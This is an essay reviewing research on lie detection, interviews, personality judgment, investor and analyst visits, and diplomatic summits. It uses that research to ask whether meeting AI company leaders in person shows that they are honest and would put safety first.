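But I think this objection is right that old friends have had years to find out whether what someone told them was true, while a judge in these experiments has to decide on the spot. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention how the liar behaved while telling it. They usually say they learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. Bond and DePaulo accept that the experiments leave out this kind of discovery. Someone who has known an AI executive for ten years may therefore have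 good evidence that the executive is honest, but they should be able to say what the executive promised and what happened next.

The judges also can't ask questions, because they are usually watching a recording. In experiments that compared people talking to the speaker with people looking on, just taking part in the conversation left accuracy about the same but made people more trusting. Across the wider literature, people judged 65% of statements true when they were talking to the speaker and 56% when they were watching someone else talk to the speaker. An ordinary conversation over dinner seems to make people more trusting without making them better at spotting lies.

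### Questions and facts that raise accuracy

Skilled questioning can make lie detection much more accurate. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports that an expert interviewed people who might have cheated and judged all 33 interviews correctly. Five other experts then conducted 89 interviews and correctly judged whether there had been cheating in 97.8% of them.

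The researchers also showed the recordings to students with no special skill. The students were right 79.1% of the time about the first set of interviews and 93.6% about a sample of the second. Ordinary people could evidently recognise a lie once somebody had asked the right questions, so the experts' advantage came largely from their questioning. This suggests an outsider could learn more about an AI executive's honesty from a recording of a tough, well-prepared interview than from a friendly private meeting.

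These results come from only six experts, who asked interviewees whether they had committed a specific act. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), which summarises Levine's review of the research, gives a lower accuracy figure of up to 77% for expert questioning. It puts accuracy at 85% for a method in which the questioner withholds evidence.

Researchers call this method the *strategic use of evidence*. The questioner learns some facts beforehand, then asks for the other person's account without revealing them. An honest person's account will usually fit the facts, while a liar who doesn't know what the questioner knows may contradict them. For instance, someone who had learned from a testing firm that it had only four days to test a new model could ask a lab employee how long outside testers had, and mention the four days only after hearing the answer.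 If the questioner mentioned them first, a dishonest employee could make up a story that fits them.

Contradictions within a single account may also help to expose a lie. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which pools 52 studies, found some evidence that liars contradict themselves more than honest people do. But an honest person with a poor memory will contradict themselves too. Levine uses himself as an example of how signs of this sort mislead. He has no visual memory, so he cannot honestly give a vivid description of something he saw.

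Levine advises ignoring demeanour, investigating before the interview, asking questions whose answers can be checked, and then checking them. He treats the verdict as provisional, because a plausible story can become implausible when new facts emerge. This takes preparation and some knowledge of the subject. It also takes a willingness to press people, which may be hard for a guest and harder for a friend.

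### Speakers who believe what they say

Almost every false statement in these experiments is a lie, because researchers tell the speakers when to lie. Outside the laboratory, people also say false things they believe. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that most definitions of deception would not count such a statement as a lie. If an employee wrongly believes that the company's tests would catch a deceptive model, a perfect lie detector would correctly report that the employee is honest.

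The employee's confidence may make their claims even harder to judge. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989), who studied eyewitnesses, thought police officers and jurors probably give more weight to a witness's confident statements than to hesitant ones. Someone who has spent two years building a company's safety tests may well express sincere confidence in them.

Checking facts can expose a false statement whether the speaker is lying or mistaken. This works for a claim about how long outside testers had with a model, but not yet for one about how the company's next model will behave, because there is nothing to check it against.

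## Experiments on predicting conduct from meetings

People who vouch for an AI company's staff are usually also predicting how the staff will act, for instance that they would stop work if their models showed signs of deception. Someone who judged the staff's honesty perfectly could still predict wrongly, because people often don't know what they will do under pressure. Psychologists have mostly tested such predictions on students and job applicants, because schools and employers record how students and employees later perform. The usual measure of success is *validity*, the correlation between a prediction and what later happened.

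### Predicting grades after an interview

An *unstructured interview* is a conversation used to judge someone, without fixed questions or scoring. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for one semester. Before the interviewers made their predictions, the researchers gave them the student's earlier average and told them it was the best statistical predictor. Most of the interviewers also predicted the grades of a second student, whom they never met, from the same kind of background information.

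Predictions made after an interview correlated .31 with the students' actual grades, compared with .61 for predictions made without one. The students' earlier grade average alone correlated .65, so the interviewers would have predicted more accurately by using that average and ignoring the interview.

Interviewers in one group could ask only questions with two possible answers. After a break halfway through the interview, the student secretly began answering by a rule instead of truthfully. The student said yes if the first letters of the last two words in the question came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you often miss class?" would get a yes, but "Do you often skip class?" would get a no.

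None of these interviews broke down, and the interviewers felt as well informed as the others did. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the statement that they could infer a lot about the student 2.85 on average. The average was 2.72 for interviewers who got truthful answers to two-option questions and 2.80 for those who could ask anything they liked. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The nonsense answers didn't make the interviewers' predictions any less accurate, which suggests that the truthful answers had not been much use.

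### Sensemaking and dilution

Dana and colleagues use the word *sensemaking* for people's ability to fit almost anything an interviewee says into a coherent story. They describe a job candidate who thought she was five minutes early when the panel thought she was 25 minutes late. The panel offered her the job on the spot, and one interviewer was impressed by how composed she had been after arriving so late. Nobody had asked whether she knew she was late, and the panel could just as easily have decided she was arrogant.

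A visitor to an AI company is just as free to interpret what they hear. If a researcher jokes about the end of the world, the visitor can put it down to nerves or indifference, depending on what they already think of the researcher. An interviewer who gets a puzzling answer can also keep asking questions until the answers fit.

Sensemaking makes useless interviews feel useful, and they can also do harm through *dilution*. People who have one good piece of evidence give it less weight when they also have a lot of irrelevant detail. The interviewers had a student's earlier grades, which were very informative, but they also had 20 minutes of conversation. Similarly, an outsider who knows that a company has dropped a safety pledge may give that fact less weight after a pleasant evening with one of its engineers, even if nobody mentioned the pledge.

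The evidence for dilution is weaker than the evidence for sensemaking. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (.28) and without one (.26). When the researchers combined the two experiments, interviews still made predictions worse overall, but the results depend on the grades of a few interviewees. I trust the finding that interviews didn't help more than the finding that they hurt.

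In the second experiment, the researchers also told viewers that half of the recordings contained random answers and asked which kind they had seen. Viewers judged 29 of the 32 truthful interviews to be truthful, but also 19 of the 32 random ones. Judges in lie-detection experiments similarly tend to believe what they are told.

People want interviews anyway. In a third experiment, 169 students read about the methods and ranked them by how much they would help predict grades. More than half ranked having no interview last, and 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

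One defence of interviews is that they can turn up a rare fact that outweighs all the other evidence. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken legs", because a formula that predicts someone's habits will fail in the week they break a leg. Dana and colleagues accept that an interview could be worthwhile if it caught the few cases that matter most, but they doubt that interviewers can tell real broken legs from false alarms. An AI researcher might mention over dinner that the company skipped a test. That would be worth knowing, but it is a fact about the company that others can check, so the guest would not need to rely on an impression of the researcher.

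### The applicants a medical school rejected

In 1979 a new law required a medical school in Houston, part of the University of Texas, to take 50 extra students late in its admissions season. The school filled the places with applicants it had rejected largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. Dana and colleagues report that by the end of medical school and one further year of training, these students' dropout rate and their academic and clinical performance did not differ meaningfully from those of the students the school had preferred.

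Eva (2012), in *Medical School Admission Using the Multiple Mini-Interview*, points out that schools cannot normally find out how rejected applicants would have done. Interviewers see successes only among the people they chose, so they have little reason to doubt their own judgement. Someone choosing which AI founders to trust has the same problem.

### What structure adds to a job interview

Employers have collected far more data than medical schools. A standard review from 1998 put validity at .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report their estimates from a year earlier, .42 and .19, in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

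Much of the revision by Sackett and colleagues concerns a statistical correction. A company can compare interview scores with job performance only for its employees. If it hired only people who interviewed well, their scores will all be high, and the correlation will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Earlier reviewers therefore adjusted the figures upwards. But in about four-fifths of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees whom the company had chosen in some other way. Sackett and colleagues argue that these studies needed little or no adjustment.

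An unstructured interview, with a validity of .19, is only slightly better than guessing. If interview scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone who scores in the top half on an unstructured interview has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with about 64% for a structured interview. Validity also varies widely between workplaces. The middle 80% of values run from .18 to .66 for structured interviews and from about zero to about .39 for unstructured ones.

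The new estimates are in dispute. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the ranking of selection methods misleading because it compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply that most of the criticisms don't concern their rule about when to correct. A newer analysis by Wingate and colleagues covers more than 30,000 people. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us?* (2024), it found that interviews account for only 9% of the variation in job performance, which corresponds to a correlation of .30.

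Structured interviews also came out ahead on the 1998 figures, so their advantage doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. Levashina (2013) counts twelve meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) and reports that they consistently favour structure. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a scale chosen beforehand. This leaves less room for sensemaking, because the interviewer can't keep changing the questions until the answers fit.

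McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled results from 86,311 people and found that questions about what applicants would do in particular situations predicted performance better than questions about their psychology. Sackett and colleagues likewise find that methods that sample the work itself tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. They count questions that begin "tell me about a time when" as a less direct way of sampling the work.

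An outsider could use this approach with AI companies by asking an executive at each one to describe the last time a safety concern delayed a product, including who raised the concern and what the delay cost. The outsider would then score the answers before comparing them. This should work better than a chat about values. But the .42 is for overall performance in ordinary jobs, and nobody knows how well any interview predicts whether an executive would halt a dangerous model.

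### Character and situation

Even an accurate view of someone's character helps predict their conduct only if character carries over from one situation to another. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that it carries over much less than people assume. He found that measures of personality seldom correlated above about .30 with what people did in a particular situation. The *person-situation debate* that followed among psychologists lasted two decades.

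Honesty was one of the first traits found to vary between situations. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave people chances to cheat in different settings and found that those who were honest in one were not particularly likely to be honest in another. Darley and Batson cite this result in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), whose experiment is now the best-known illustration of Mischel's view that traits predict behavior poorly across situations.

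Darley and Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. Half were asked to talk about the Good Samaritan, the Bible story of a traveller who helps a wounded stranger after two religious men have passed him by. The others were asked to talk about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

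Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those who had to go straight over and 10% of those who were late. A few students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Scores on a questionnaire about what religion meant to the students did not predict who would help.

In interviews, almost all the students who had hurried past said that, on reflection, the man might have needed help. Some had not seen stopping to help as a moral decision at the time. Others seemed anxious, and Darley and Batson think they felt torn because the assistant was relying on them to arrive. An AI engineer with a launch date may be in a similar position, since colleagues are relying on the launch and it is easy to put off thinking about a warning sign.

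The experiment is weaker evidence against character as a predictor of conduct than it appears. It included only 40 students, and the 10% figure represents one student out of ten. Students preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan helped more often than the others (53% against 29%), and a larger experiment might have shown that the difference was not due to chance. All the students were training for religious work, so they may have differed little in kindness, which the questionnaire did not measure.

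David Funder and Daniel Ozer published the most effective reply to Mischel in 1983. Situations had seemed powerful partly because nobody had measured their effects on the same scale as those of personality. When Funder and Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments into correlations, most came to about .4, not much above Mischel's .30. In the seminary experiment, the correlation between being in a hurry and helping was −.37. Psychologists now broadly agree that personality and circumstances both affect what people do (Cochran, 2017).

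Later research on honesty also gives more support to the idea that character predicts conduct. Psychologists now measure a trait called Honesty-Humility, which includes sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* cites a large re-analysis in which people who scored higher on this trait were less dishonest, with a medium-to-large effect. But in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, people who chose to cheat scored 3.18 on average and people who played fair scored 3.30, a difference that could be due to chance. These scores also come from long questionnaires, which few AI executives will fill in for people they meet socially.

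### Averaging many observations

Seymour Epstein, another critic of Mischel, argued in 1979 that one act is a poor test of a trait, just as one question is a poor test of mathematical ability. Averaging behavior over many occasions cancels out much of the effect of luck and particular circumstances.

A standard formula gives the size of the gain. Suppose that someone's honesty on any one occasion correlates *r* with their honesty on any other. Their average over *n* occasions then correlates with their average over another *n* occasions at

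*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If people's conduct on one occasion correlates .20 with their conduct on another, their average conduct over ten occasions correlates .71 with their average over the next ten, and over a hundred occasions the correlation with the next hundred is .96. So conduct can be very stable over the long run even when single acts are only weakly related.

But averaging helps much less with predicting one new occasion. The correlation is then *r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which is .38 after ten observations and cannot exceed √*r*, or about .45, however many there are. Someone who has watched an executive respond to a hundred safety complaints may predict very well how the executive will treat the next hundred. But a decision about whether to halt one particular model at enormous cost is a single occasion. It may also be unlike anything that came before, in which case even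 .45 is too high.

### Acquaintance and first impressions

Funder also described four steps needed to judge another person's trait correctly. The person has to do something that expresses the trait, and do it where the judge can see. The judge then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If the trait is willingness to give up revenue for safety, most meetings with AI lab staff fail at the first step, because nothing in them requires anyone to give up revenue.

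*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled studies in which people rated the personalities of 44,178 others. Seeing someone more often made ratings somewhat more accurate, but large gains required a close relationship. The table gives the average correlation between two people's ratings of the same person.

| Trait | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
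| Extraversion | .46 | .37 | .40 |
| Conscientiousness | .37 | .32 | .28 |
| Emotional stability | .38 | .28 | .23 |
| Agreeableness | .34 | .29 | .27 |

When rating someone's personality, work colleagues agree with each other only a little more than strangers do, and on extraversion they agree less. Raters can agree and still be wrong, and the figures for strangers may be inflated because strangers in these studies often watched the same short scene and may have shared the same stereotypes. Strangers do much worse on some traits when their ratings are compared with people's self-ratings. Connelly and Ones cite an earlier analysis in which strangers' ratings correlated .39 with self-ratings for extraversion, but −.01 for agreeableness.

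Being close to someone helps least in judging traits that other people value highly on moral or social grounds, such as agreeableness, because everyone has a reason to hide bad behaviour and display good behaviour. Honesty and concern for safety are surely such traits at an AI company. Friends may also find it hard to separate how agreeable someone is from how much they like them.

Ratings by other people predicted job performance and academic achievement considerably better than self-ratings did. But Connelly and Ones calculate that if two raters typically correlate at .30, it takes ten raters to produce a reliable average. One former colleague's opinion of an AI executive, even a candid one, is therefore a weak measurement. Averaging the opinions of ten former colleagues who formed them separately would be much better.

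Some evidence supports quick impressions. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* describes a meta-analysis by Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal of studies in which strangers watched people briefly and judged them. Their judgements correlated .39 with outcomes such as teachers' effectiveness and supervisors' evaluations, which is about as good as a structured interview. Longer observation did not make the judgements more accurate, so a dinner guest may learn in the first few minutes most of what they would learn from the whole dinner.

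Quick impressions also work best for qualities that are easy to see. In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, people were about twice as accurate about easily observed traits as about hidden ones. A short clip of a teacher in class shows part of the job itself, but visitors who meet an AI lab executive don't see them decide whether to release an unsafe model.

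### Trustworthy faces

People start judging trustworthiness before anyone speaks. According to *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities*, they form fairly stable opinions of strangers from photographs seen for a tenth of a second. They also agree to some extent about which faces look trustworthy.

This agreement is only weakly connected to how people behave. Some researchers study sexual unfaithfulness because they can ask people about it. *Impressions of sexual unfaithfulness and their accuracy show a degree of universality* describes accuracy from faces as very small but above chance. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, men who saw photographs of two women picked the more faithful one more often than chance. They showed no accuracy when they rated women one at a time, which is how a visitor to an AI company usually rates people.

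Faces affect decisions anyway. In *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism*, Leger, Dong and colleagues (2023) note that looking trustworthy predicts how people fare in economic exchanges and criminal sentencing. In their own study, people rated faces with unusual shapes as less trustworthy. In *Facial impression of trustworthiness biases statement credibility unless suppressed by facemask*, Marini, Paglieri and colleagues (2022) found that a speaker's face can also affect whether people believe a statement. Someone who read the statement without seeing the speaker would avoid this bias.

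*The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, reports that people can judge surprisingly well from executives' faces how much profit their companies make. This may be because faces reveal ability or because profitable companies prefer to appoint people who look like executives, but neither explanation involves honesty.

### Dinners, visits and years of shared work

I don't think a dinner can support the claim that an AI company's staff would stop if they saw something alarming. It can show that a researcher is outgoing and perhaps thoughtful. A guest who wants to keep irrelevant impressions from diluting their judgment could write down beforehand how likely the company is to keep a particular commitment, then change that estimate afterwards only in response to something specific they learned.

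Someone who spends weeks in an office, as Roose did at Anthropic, may see how people treat each other and what they argue about. But a longer visit adds little unless the visitor becomes close to the staff, who have good reasons to stay guarded around a journalist. The visitor also has to be there when safety conflicts with something the company wants, because otherwise the visit provides evidence of the staff's temperament but very little of their restraint.

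Impressions formed over years of shared work are the most reliable, provided that the colleague saw the relevant conduct. Someone who can describe what an executive did on the five occasions when a test result threatened a launch date has a sample of the conduct that outsiders want to predict. Sitting near the executive for ten years and finding them kind does not provide that sample. People who worked with Amodei at OpenAI saw him argue for safety against colleagues who usually won, which is evidence that he will press the point when it is unpopular. They did not see him choose between safety and the revenue of a company he ran.

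## Investors, analysts and diplomats who judge leaders in person

Investors and heads of government have much stronger reasons to judge people well than students, who lose nothing if they misjudge an interviewee. An investor who backs the wrong founder loses money, and a head of government who trusts the wrong leader may lose a war. Researchers can compare some of these judgements with what happened next, but they can't decide who meets whom, so it is hard to tell how much a meeting contributed to the judgement.

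### Enthusiasm in start-up pitches

Accelerators invest small sums in very young companies and help them grow. Applicants usually submit a short video in which the founders introduce themselves and their idea. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, collected 1,139 of these videos from applicants to five large American accelerators. Each accelerator offers a standard sum, so it decides only whether to invest.

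Software scored the founders' faces ten times a second for emotions such as happiness, anger and fear. Other programs rated how excited and positive the founders sounded, and counted positive, negative and warm words. Hu and Ma combined the scores into a single measure of positivity, which depends mostly on tone of voice and very little on smiles or choice of words. When people compared pairs of videos, they agreed with the software almost 90% of the time about which was more positive.

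Accelerators funded 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% of the least positive fifth. The link between positivity and funding hardly changed when Hu and Ma controlled for the pitch's content and the founders' education and work experience.

The companies with more positive pitches later had fewer employees, raised less venture capital and were less likely to list on a stock market or find a buyer. The same was true among the 270 companies that had received early investment. For those companies, an enthusiastic pitch was evidence against success, with a likelihood ratio below 1.

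Hu and Ma think investors set a lower bar for passionate founders and backed reserved ones only if the business looked very promising. They don't conclude that enthusiasm harms a company. A lower bar would explain why positive founders did worse among companies that received investment, but it doesn't easily explain why they also did worse in the full sample, which includes companies that investors turned down.

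In a separate experiment, MBA students watched ten pitches, chose which companies to invest in and estimated each one's chance of success. About 80% of the effect of delivery on their choices came through those estimates, and the other 20% seemed to be a preference for positive founders. So delivery influenced the students mostly by giving them mistaken beliefs about the companies, which they presumably held sincerely. Someone who enjoys meeting an AI company's staff may also think more highly of its safety work without noticing that the enjoyment is the reason.

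A less positive delivery hurt all-female founding teams about nine times as much as all-male ones. In mixed teams, only the men's delivery seemed to matter, although that sample was small.

Accelerators might have judged these founders better if they had met them and asked questions instead of relying on recordings. But company boards meet the people they hire and seem to make a similar mistake. Hu and Ma cite research by Kaplan and Sorensen which found that interpersonal skills made boards about 20% more likely to hire an executive. At companies backed by venture capital, chief executives with better interpersonal skills later performed worse.

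### Chief executives before a stock market listing

Before a company first sells shares to the public, its executives spend two or three weeks presenting to large investors, on a tour called a roadshow. The presentations mostly repeat what the company has already published, so investors go largely to see the managers. Blankespoor, Hendricks and Miller (2017) tested in *Perceptions and Price* whether the impression a chief executive makes is related to the price investors pay.

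Researchers took 30 seconds of video from each of 224 chief executives' presentations and filtered the sound so that viewers could hear the rhythm of the speech but not the words. At least 40 online workers rated each executive's competence, trustworthiness and attractiveness on a seven-point scale. An average rating one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much the ratings typically varied) went with a company valuation between 7.2% and 27.9% higher at the end of the first day's trading. The estimate accounts for the company's finances and the executive's age, sex and experience. The link was stronger when the company's prospectus used more uncertain language, which suggests that investors rely more on impressions when they have less other information.

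If investors had overpaid for shares because executives made a good impression, those shares should have done badly later. Blankespoor and colleagues found no reliable sign of this, but their estimates of later returns are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. They also found no sign that companies with better-rated executives became more profitable. Better-rated executives were less likely to leave their jobs over about three years, though not over the first two. The raters may have noticed real ability, or boards may be slower to dismiss people who come across well.

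Of the ratings, trustworthiness matters most for AI safety, and it had the weakest link with valuation. Blankespoor and colleagues suggest that investors may leave it to auditors and regulators to detect dishonesty. The ratings also varied with factors unrelated to honesty. Executives who spoke in front of an investment bank's logo scored about 0.28 points lower for trustworthiness than similar executives who didn't.

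The raters stood in for investors, whose own impressions nobody recorded. Better companies may also attract more impressive executives, so some of the higher price may reflect the company rather than the impression. The study shows that impressions and prices are correlated, but not how much investors would have paid for the same company under a less impressive chief executive.

### What analysts gain from visiting companies

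The best evidence in favour of visiting in person comes from financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Since 2009 the Shenzhen Stock Exchange in China has required companies to disclose visits from analysts and investors. *Seeing is believing* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2016) analysed records of 6,651 visits to 931 companies and found that analysts' forecasts improved more after a visit than the forecasts of analysts who had not visited.

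Analysts choose which companies to visit, but lasting differences between analysts or companies are unlikely to explain the result. Before the visits, the visitors' forecasts were about as accurate as everyone else's. Analysts were also more accurate about the companies they visited than about others they followed that year, and more accurate about a given company in the years they visited it. However, analysts may also do extra research before a trip, and Cheng and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain.

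Investors' visits also predict how companies will do. *Investor Corporate Visits and Predictable Returns* (So, Wang and Zhang, 2024) found that companies with unusually many visits later had stock returns about 0.7 to 1 percentage point a month higher than those with unusually few. The frequently visited companies' underlying performance also improved. The investors may have learned something useful on site, or they may have visited companies they already expected to do well.

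### Reading people or seeing operations

Analysts seem to have gained mostly from seeing operations and asking about them. On a typical visit, they talk to divisional managers and investor relations staff, then tour the premises. Top executives joined only 15.2% of the visits that companies recorded in 2013. Visits helped most with manufacturers and other companies with many physical assets, which makes sense if analysts were learning from what they saw in the factories. If they had mainly been judging character, visits to software companies should have helped just as much.

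Private talks with top executives have a weaker record. Cheng and colleagues describe a study by Soltes of 75 private interactions, mostly phone calls, between analysts and the top executives of one large American company. The analysts' forecasts did not become more accurate afterwards. Executives at other companies might have been more informative.

The pandemic provided another test by moving many visits online. Analysts who chose an online visit may have differed from those who travelled, so Kang and Li (2025), in *Seeing is believing*, used the number of COVID-19 infections in the city where each analyst worked. An outbreak there made travel harder for reasons largely unrelated to the company under review. This is closer to assigning visits at random than anything else in this literature, though an outbreak could also have disrupted an analyst's work in other ways. Online visits did not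 keep forecasts as accurate as site visits did. Analysts on a video call can still ask questions and watch a manager's face, so the loss probably came from not seeing the site or from missing informal conversations there.

Some evidence supports meeting leaders in person. According to Cheng and colleagues, research by Green and others found that analysts who host investor conferences, where they mostly deal with top executives, have better information than other analysts. The conferences were more useful for companies with fewer physical assets. Much of what an AI company owns isn't physical, so talking to its leaders may be more useful than touring its offices. But the analysts who host conferences may already be well connected, which could explain their better information. And an executive who explains a product gives the analyst facts about the business, which the analyst can use without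 judging the executive's character.

These studies measured forecasts of earnings and returns, which investors can check within months. None tested whether visitors could tell honest managers from dishonest ones. Still, the studies suggest that a visitor to an AI company should ask to watch a team test a model.

Visiting one company can make people worse at judging others. *You can't have it both ways*, by You, Wu and colleagues, found that after analysts visited a company, their forecasts for companies they hadn't visited became less accurate, especially when the visited company was complex. The likely reason is that analysts have limited attention. Someone who spends weeks inside one AI company may therefore become a worse judge of its rivals.

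### How leaders judge each other's sincerity

Diplomats are in a position closer to that of an outsider meeting AI lab staff, since they need to know whether the other side means what it says. Scholars of international relations had mostly focused on costly signals as evidence of sincerity. In *The Personal Touch*, Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) argue that leaders also treat their personal impressions of one another as credible evidence. Their main examples are Neville Chamberlain's view of Germany in the 1930s and Ronald Reagan's view of the Soviet Union in the 1980s. They add the 1961 Vienna summit between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev to show that a meeting can also leave a bad impression. They present these cases as an initial plausibility check on the theory. A handful of cases can show that leaders sometimes reason this way, but not how often they do or how often they are right.

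Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares leaders with their own intelligence agencies, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Leaders gave a lot of weight to vivid evidence, such as how a rival came across in a meeting, and to whatever fitted their existing theories. Intelligence agencies relied more on the rival's military strength to infer intentions, because they spend most of their resources tracking weapons and troops. Yarhi-Milo told *Princeton Alumni Weekly* that leaders at a summit think of themselves as intelligence analysts, and that their conclusions sometimes have more effect than the intelligence reports.

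Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish who judged correctly, because that would require knowing what the rival leaders intended. But American intelligence agencies made at least one serious mistake in the 1980s, when they overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending. This contributed to their tendency to overstate Soviet hostility. Even an accurate count of missiles would not have revealed what the Soviet leaders planned to do, though counting seems more rigorous than judging a leader in person.

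### Chamberlain and Hitler

In September 1938 Hitler was threatening to invade Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region with a large German-speaking population. Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany on 15 September to meet him for the first time, at his mountain retreat. According to Scroll.in, Chamberlain wrote to his sister Ida that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but had the impression that Hitler could be relied on to keep his word.

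When they met again a week later, Chamberlain had won agreement for Germany to take the Sudetenland. Hitler said this was no longer enough and demanded that German troops occupy it almost immediately. At the end of the month, Chamberlain signed an agreement in Munich that gave Hitler most of what he wanted. German troops marched into Prague the following March.

Chamberlain noticed Hitler's ruthlessness and still got the most important question wrong. He also had plenty of other evidence, since Germany had annexed Austria that spring and its rapid rearmament had shifted the military balance in its favour. The best warning in the talks themselves was that Hitler changed his terms as soon as Britain met them. The AI companies' weakened pledges to pause are a similar warning.

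It is harder to say how much the meetings changed British policy. Chamberlain badly wanted to avoid war before he met Hitler, and he may have trusted him because he needed to. He could also have thought Hitler a liar and still made a deal to gain time to rearm.

Winston Churchill judged Hitler far better than Chamberlain did, though Chamberlain had met Hitler and Churchill never had. Engelsberg Ideas' *The political power of knowing your enemy* reports that Churchill invited Hitler to dinner in 1932, but Hitler didn't turn up. Churchill later suggested that Hitler was so charming that it was better not to have met him. Churchill and Chamberlain differed in much more than whom they had met, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a meeting.

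### Reagan and Gorbachev

Reagan's trust in the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev turned out much better. They held four summits between November 1985 and May 1988, with long private conversations, and Reagan came to regard Gorbachev as a friend. He repeatedly cited these meetings as a reason to believe that Gorbachev wanted to reduce tensions. *Social bonding in diplomacy* reports that in 1987 Gorbachev told the Soviet leadership he had also been struck by the "human factor" in dealing with Reagan. Soviet troops left Afghanistan, and in 1989 Gorbachev let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army.

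A month after his first summit with Gorbachev, Reagan still thought that Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals, and he continued to see Soviet aims as expansionist until mid-1987. His view changed as Gorbachev accepted an arms treaty that required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. Reagan had also privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and some of them began to receive exit permits. The permits were a small concession, but they allowed Reagan to check whether Gorbachev acted on what he heard in private.

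Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, had much less contact with Gorbachev and never changed his mind. He said that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal meant the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims. This difference doesn't prove that meeting Gorbachev allowed Reagan to see what Weinberger missed, because Weinberger had been more hostile to the Soviet Union from the start, and nobody knows how four summits would have affected his opinion.

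Reagan's impressions of Gorbachev matched Gorbachev's actions, so we can't tell from this case how much the impressions added. Chamberlain's impression of Hitler conflicted with what Hitler was doing. Someone who had met neither leader and looked only at actions that involved risk or sacrifice would have distrusted Hitler by the end of September 1938 and begun to trust Gorbachev by 1988.

The best example of a personal judgement that added something is a smaller one, George Shultz's decision to believe Eduard Shevardnadze. In September 1987 Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, privately told Shultz, the American secretary of state, that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz had come to trust him and believed him, five months before Gorbachev publicly confirmed the decision. The withdrawal began the next spring and ended in February 1989, a little later than Shevardnadze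 had said. His assurance concerned a single decision that he was in a position to know about.

Even a correct judgement of a leader may not predict what the leader's country will do. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4*, a discussion of a book on trust between leaders, points out that civil servants and generals can obstruct an agreement, and that powerful people who were not at a summit may not share the trust it produced. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to overthrow Gorbachev. If they had succeeded, Reagan could have judged Gorbachev correctly and still misjudged what the Soviet Union would do.

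## Theranos and FTX: how eminent backers were misled

The frauds at Theranos, a blood-testing company, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, deceived former cabinet secretaries, generals, venture capitalists and a moral philosopher. Most had met the founder, and some had known them for years. Both cases ended in criminal trials, where several backers testified about why they had believed what they were told. Other records show what the backers could have checked.

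### The Theranos board

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, aged 19, and later said the company had a small machine that could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The machine it used on patients ran only about a dozen kinds of test, and Theranos ran the rest on other companies' equipment. The SEC, the American financial regulator, said in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) that Holmes and the company's president, Sunny Balwani, raised more than $700 million from investors with false or exaggerated claims.

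By 2014 Theranos's board included George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, William Perry, a former secretary of defence, and James Mattis, a retired Marine general. Two other directors knew medicine: Bill Frist, a heart surgeon before he entered the Senate, and William Foege, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control. But none of the directors specialised in laboratory testing. They could judge whether Holmes was impressive and whether the army might want her machine, but not whether its results were accurate.

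Mattis testified at Holmes's trial in 2021. He had invested about $85,000 of his own money in Theranos and hoped its machine would help treat wounded troops. He had not known that the company ran most of its tests on other companies' machines, and he said he eventually no longer knew what to believe about Theranos. As a director, he was supposed to oversee the chief executive, but he got most of his information about the technology from Holmes herself.

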